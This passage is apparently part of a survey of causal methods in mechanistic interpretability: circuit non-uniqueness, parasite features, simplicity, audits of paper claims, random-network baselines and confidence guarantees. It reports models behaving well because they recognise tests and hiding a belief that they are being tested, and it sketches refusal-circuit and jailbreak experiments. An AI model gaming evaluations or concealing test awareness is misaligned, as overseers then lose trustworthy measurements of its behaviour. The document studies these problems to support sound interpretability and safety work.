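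In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) made the search manageable by examining small groups of neurons. The company Goodfire had prompted the study by showing that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used smaller models and different groups of neurons to ask how many neurons in such a group are necessary.

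The questions had two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of them. Each test replaced the activations of the neurons in the subset with their activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer "flips" if the model then ranks Simba above Scar.

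| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The last column gives the number of questions where two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer, so neither subset was necessary for the change.

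Disjoint subsets don't have to be different mechanisms. In these groups, the effects of individual neurons were fairly close to additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.8, and this preference starts at 3. Any four neurons then flip the answer, because 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the group contains three disjoint subsets that can flip it. If the preference starts at 6, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and a group of 12 can't contain two disjoint subsets of eight. The number of disjoint subsets changes with the model's initial preference, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases.

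Yavuz's data fit this account. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the initial preference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. This comparison is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The study covers at most 11 questions per model, and its method of choosing neurons favours those that have an effect on their own.

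In another, more worrying experiment by Yavuz, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had practically no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons had similar effects on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. They therefore passed the usual checks for neurons that matter to a task.

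But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they probably supply a constant that the model needs and don't encode anything about a particular city. Zeroing the neurons should do damage under either explanation, so it can't distinguish between them. Swapping values between questions can, because it should change the output substantially only if the neurons encode the capital.

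For the two-step questions, the same control showed that part of the effect came from general disruption rather than information about Simba. Activations from an unrelated question typically lowered the model's preference by 85–92% of its original value, compared with 152–189% for activations from the matching first step.

### Would linear maps solve the problem?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't memorise every input as the map in the theorem does. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps reached high accuracy only as the model learned the indirect-object task, while the most flexible map had high accuracy from the start. Sutter and colleagues considered this suggestive evidence for the restriction but could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps.

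Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They tested an absurd rule of grammar, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Suppose that one coordinate, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Gender has no effect on the verb. Now we rewrite the activations with a reversible linear map:

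z₁ = g

z₂ = n − 1.5g

For "the man", z₂ is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. If we copy z₁ = 1 from "the woman" and reverse the map, n becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the verb turns plural. Copying z₁ from "the man" to "the woman" makes n equal to −4, so the verb stays singular. The patch makes the network appear to use gender to choose the verb because the map created that connection. The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature. The dormant pathways in the previous section work similarly, but here the network can use both coordinates in normal operation.

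They found this false rule in Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Nobody would believe the rule, so it does little harm. A more plausible algorithm, proposed for two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, had a variable for carrying the one. Copying this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible map found one that worked well.

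One direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a different direction moved the answer up or down by ten. Removing both only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently doesn't need them to add. Later layers could have compensated, but removing a variable that carries the one should have lowered accuracy more than this.

*Parasite Features* proves that such false variables exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another reliably changes the output. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. Restricting explanations to linear maps therefore rules out many false ones, but a high score still doesn't show that a remaining explanation is correct.

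### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but there is more than one way to measure simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three: the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. The choice of measure can matter in practice, because the paper also cites two published explanations of the same model that contradict each other.

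Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether we should reject a completely different explanation only because it involves one more neuron. Training rewards a network's outputs, so there is no obvious reason to expect the network to compute them in the way that is shortest to describe.

Describing a network in larger parts also simplifies it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of whole components are consistent within a task. But circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same components, so they reveal little about how the model does any one task. Circuits made of individual neurons differ between tasks, but are not consistent within a task.

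### Treating equivalent explanations as one

The number of explanations is less of a problem if many of them are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Researchers can't check every possible network, so they use an approximate test of whether two models share an algorithm. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged, and then compare activations. If a model's own variants are no more similar to it than the other model is, the two models probably share an algorithm. The score runs from 0, for models that are always distinguishable, to 1.

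They checked the test on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This is consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

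This is a promising way to test whether an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one. It doesn't help us choose between two explanations of the same network, because it compares networks without identifying their algorithms. It also requires a known circuit to determine which components are safe to alter, and that circuit may not be unique.

### Redescriptions and rival predictions

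Two explanations can use different variables and still predict the same result for every experiment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example that fits the task with two pairs of objects. One description has a variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair matches, and the answer is "true" if the two variables have the same value. The other keeps the variable for the left pair but replaces the one for the right pair with a variable for the final answer.

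Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the first description, switching the left variable to "no match" changes the answer to "true". In the second, switching the left variable alone doesn't change the answer, because the answer has its own variable. These results are consistent because the first experiment holds the right pair fixed, while the second holds the answer fixed. We can reproduce the first experiment in the second description by switching the left and answer variables together. This ambiguity is harmless because we can translate each description into the other without losing information.

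It can still matter to someone who wants to edit the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, we may still not know where the network represents each variable.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that varying the inputs led the circuit search to circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Finding a different circuit for each kind of input therefore does not show that the model has a specialised mechanism for each.

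Whether two circuits conflict depends on what we claim about them. The two circuits with a 4.1% overlap can both be sufficient for the indirect-object task, but they can't both be necessary, because each one works after researchers delete nearly all of the other. The same is true of Yavuz's disjoint subsets.

Méloux and colleagues mention the possibility of accepting several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that use different terms but predict the same results. This is reasonable for explanations that differ only in their terms, but not for the carry variable in Llama, because an explanation in which the model uses that variable to add predicts that removing it will greatly reduce accuracy.

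The two XOR algorithms are a less clear case. Each correctly predicts the result of every interchange on the neurons it is mapped to, so those experiments can't be used to choose between them. The algorithms could still predict different results for other interventions, such as setting a neuron to a value that no input produces, or changing neurons from both mappings at once. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with prediction and generalisation. For XOR, that would mean finding an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different outputs and carrying it out.

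## How much must be established before a causal claim about a network is useful?

If several explanations of a network can pass the same tests, a researcher who finds one must decide how much to claim. An engineer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless medical questions may need only an edit that works. An auditor who wants to predict when the model will refuse also needs to know why the edit works and on which prompts it would fail. Researchers disagree about how much of this a paper should establish, or at least write down.

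### Stating the assumptions

Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a network's internals should specify its estimand, the kind of intervention it concerns, and the set of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. For example, interchange interventions can't distinguish the two XOR algorithms.

Their main reason is practical. Some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when a user rephrases the question, and steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change a model's behaviour, can go wrong on new kinds of input. Suppose a method for finding a "sentiment" direction works only if sentiment and topic varied separately in the data. If the paper states this condition, a user can check it before relying on the direction, but if the paper omits it, the user may learn about it only when the method fails.

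Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, turn this into a rule for papers:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
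5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The example to follow is economics, where researchers still argue about assumptions but expect each other to state them. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the score measures the behaviour of interest.

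Supporters of requiring papers to list their causal assumptions mainly cite GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Kevin Wang and colleagues published the circuit without listing these assumptions, and Makelov and colleagues later showed that patches can work through dormant pathways. The assumption that patches avoid such pathways clearly matters, but a compulsory list might not have exposed the problem sooner, because someone would first have had to think of dormant pathways.

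### Judging methods by what they achieve

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead start from a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. They then choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem in current models, and try the simplest methods on it first. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the goal.

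This view grew out of their work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on the method and judged it mainly by how accurately and sparsely it reconstructed activations, which was weak evidence of whether it was useful. Testing it on tasks was more informative. For example, they had expected probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features to cope better with new kinds of data, but they were mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team gave the method a lower priority but didn't abandon it.

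One example of a useful result comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model, but the increase was still a good reason to distrust the 0% rate.

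The 8% is harder to interpret. If subtracting the vector only made the model less suspicious, 8% may be a fair estimate of how often it would misbehave in similar situations outside a test. If subtracting it also weakened the model's judgement about what is harmful, the edit itself caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. This identification problem arises even though the researchers chose the task for practical reasons.

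Joshi and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy can mislead in this way, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could differ from the goal and to try other kinds of data.

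The two positions therefore lead to many of the same experiments. Nanda and colleagues even count testing a prediction as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. The positions still differ on whether a method that works also needs a stated account of why it works. Such an account matters more for deception or future models, where nobody can run the real test in advance, than when the test closely resembles the intended use and failures are easy to notice.

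How strong a claim must be also depends on its use. A linear classifier can work with rotated coordinates, but Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model requires separating a group of related concepts from the others, and that editing a piece of knowledge requires separating individual concepts.

### Where practice is heading

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has shifted towards more pragmatic work that is likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved.

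These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. The second question is causal, so a more practical agenda still needs causal evidence.

Such evidence can come from outside the method, as it did for one of Anthropic's newer tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers used independent methods to check what the tool suggested about Claude Opus 4.6, including that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating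 a deliberately misaligned model, which then outperformed the baselines. This is good evidence that the descriptions help investigators find problems, but any particular description could still be wrong.

### What published papers claim

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals. They compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that each method reached with the level that the claim's wording suggested. For example, a patching experiment measures the average effect of an intervention, but a paper may report that a component "encodes" a concept or that the researchers have found "the" circuit. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence.

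This was a pilot study, and its result depends on how the researchers interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use only to mean that a probe can read the concept. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. They also report that the main annotator was less confident about claims with larger gaps. However, agreement between annotators about confidence was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That low score weakens the finding about confidence, but it doesn't measure agreement on the gaps themselves.

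Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, partly by searching their main text. None had a section on its identifying assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. None tested whether an assumption was false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a good validation score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three partly did so. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were written to show how such scores can fail. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover several methods, so we can't infer from these numbers how common the problem is.

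In Lin and Liu's larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers but saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the papers. That finding adds little to the smaller audit, because an abstract rarely shows whether the paper has such a section. Between 19 and 26 papers seemed to use validation scores in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

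Agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26 on a similar scale. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules or abstracts too short to settle the question would also lower agreement. The small audit of main texts is therefore better evidence that disclosure is missing. Lin and Liu say their case doesn't depend on how common the problem is, because any causal conclusion requires assumptions.

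They also respond to the worry that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that matter and findings that could refute them. Papers that describe a network without making causal claims would be exempt.

### Comparing the result with a random network

One way to test a finding is to repeat the analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and see whether the method still finds an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from an equivalent test in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

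Suppose a probe for sentiment is right 75% of the time on a trained network, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On 20 copies of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe is right 68% of the time on average and never more than 71%. If training made no difference, the chance that the trained network would beat all 20 copies is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The result is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, but only 7 of the 25 points above guessing seem to depend on training.

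Besides using random weights as a baseline, a researcher can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. These comparisons test different things, and many take little compute even for large models. The paper exempts exploratory work from its advice because that work is meant to suggest hypotheses. It does apply the advice to pragmatic research, because a method can also seem useful on a task for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

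A random network is too easy a comparison for some claims. For example, it never refuses a request, so almost any refusal circuit would look impressive next to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recommends comparing a circuit with random, equally large sets of components from the same trained model. Beating this baseline shows that the chosen components matter more than typical ones, but the baseline doesn't help researchers choose between two circuits that both beat it.

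### How much circuits vary

Because a connection's effect varies between prompts, a circuit may depend on which prompts the researchers used. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the average. Exact effects take too long to compute for every connection, so researchers usually rely on faster approximations. With one common approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

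To see how this affects the final circuit, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

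Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two choices of settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections for the task of naming a later year. The circuits seemed about equally good, since their answers differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively, but they had only three connections in common (an overlap of 0.086).

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between resampled versions is above 0.8. They also recommend reporting results for several strengths of intervention. Unstable results may come from noisy approximations or too few prompts, so they don't prove that the network has several equally valid circuits. The study covered only one family of search methods and three simple tasks.

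### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Researchers often run some interventions, look at the result, and then decide whether to run more. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Each additional look adds another chance of error, and a researcher who stops when the result looks good is more likely to stop at an interval that misses the true value.

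*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence intervals that are valid at every sample size at once. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard interval checked only once, after 2,000 runs, is accurate to within 3.0 percentage points. The simplest interval that allows a check after every run is accurate to within 7.0 points. A better version also accounts for how much the scores vary. They varied little on GPT-2's indirect-object task, so this version was accurate to within about 0.5 points.

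The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions they suspect will fail. It gives these results less weight, so the average still describes the original mix of tests.

On the indirect-object task, Asiaee tested how much of the model's preference for the right name returned after restoring a circuit of 13 attention heads. It took only 102 runs to establish, with 95% confidence, that the circuit restored at least 90% of the preference on average. A circuit of three heads met the same standard after 110 runs. The guarantee is useful for showing that a circuit does what researchers say it does, but it can't show which of the two circuits is the model's mechanism. Asiaee says the method addresses estimation from limited data and leaves identification open.

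The guarantee also applies only to the kind of intervention tested. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256, then swapped the values of corresponding units between images in both versions. The two versions agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Readers of a paper that reported "99% fidelity" would also need to know the swap probability.

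### Rewriting "this circuit causes refusal"

Suppose that researchers find 20 attention heads in a chat model and report that "this circuit causes refusal". This doesn't specify which prompts they mean, what they did to the heads, or how large the effect is. A more useful version would be:

*For single requests in English from our collection of harmful requests, we replace the outputs of these 20 heads at the last word of the prompt with their values on a matched harmless request. This lowers the probability of refusal by at least 50 percentage points on average.*

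The collection defines the prompt distribution. It might cover ten kinds of harm in equal numbers and contain no jailbreaks. A matched pair might be "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?", with the second prompt supplying the replacement values. The estimand is

P(refusal) − P(refusal | do(20 heads = their values on the matched harmless request))

where both probabilities are averages over the harmful requests. Here are some invented results for 1,000 pairs:

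| Heads replaced | Source of the new values | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95% |
| The 20 heads | Matched harmless request | 30% |
| 20 random heads, average of 20 sets | Matched harmless request | 91% |
| The 20 heads | Another harmful request | 93% |
| All the other heads | Matched harmless request | 40% |

The estimated effect is 95 − 30 = 65 points. If the researchers fixed the number of pairs in advance and analyzed the results only once, the 95% confidence interval is about 56 to 74 points, so the claim of an effect of at least 50 points holds. Patching random heads has an effect of only 4 points. Patching in values from another harmful request also changes little, which suggests that the original patch doesn't stop refusals just by disrupting the model.

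Barez and colleagues define scores for how necessary and how sufficient a set of components is. The necessity score is the share of the behaviour lost when researchers replace the set, here 1 − 30/95 ≈ 0.68. The sufficiency score is the share that remains when they replace everything else. If we count only attention heads, this is 40/95 ≈ 0.42. The 20 heads therefore matter a lot, but they produce less than half of the refusals without the other heads, so calling them "the refusal circuit" would be misleading.

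Interpreting the 65 points requires further assumptions, and each of them could be wrong:

| Assumption | Test that could refute it | What survives if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The matched requests differ only in harmfulness | Check whether the patched model explains how to poison the dog or how to feed it | The heads carry some difference between the requests, perhaps only the verb |
| A model that stops refusing is complying | Count garbled and irrelevant answers separately | The patch prevents refusals, but may not produce compliance |
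| The patch works through the model's normal pathways | Repeat it while keeping later neurons within their normal ranges | The patch prevents refusals, possibly by a route that the model doesn't normally use |
| The effect is similar for other requests | Repeat the experiment with new topics, other languages and longer conversations | The average effect on the original kind of request |

The researchers should also say in advance what would refute the main claim. For example, they could withdraw it if the whole interval on 1,000 new pairs is below 50 points. If the interval includes 50, they would need more pairs to decide.

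Suppose they also want to claim that jailbreaks work by changing these heads. To test this, they can take requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers when a jailbreak is added, and copy the heads' values from the plain version into the jailbroken one. If the model still complies, changes in these heads alone don't explain those jailbreaks, which may act through other components or later in the network. The 65-point effect on plain requests would still be real, but it would be no reason to expect restoring these heads to protect the model from jailbreaks.
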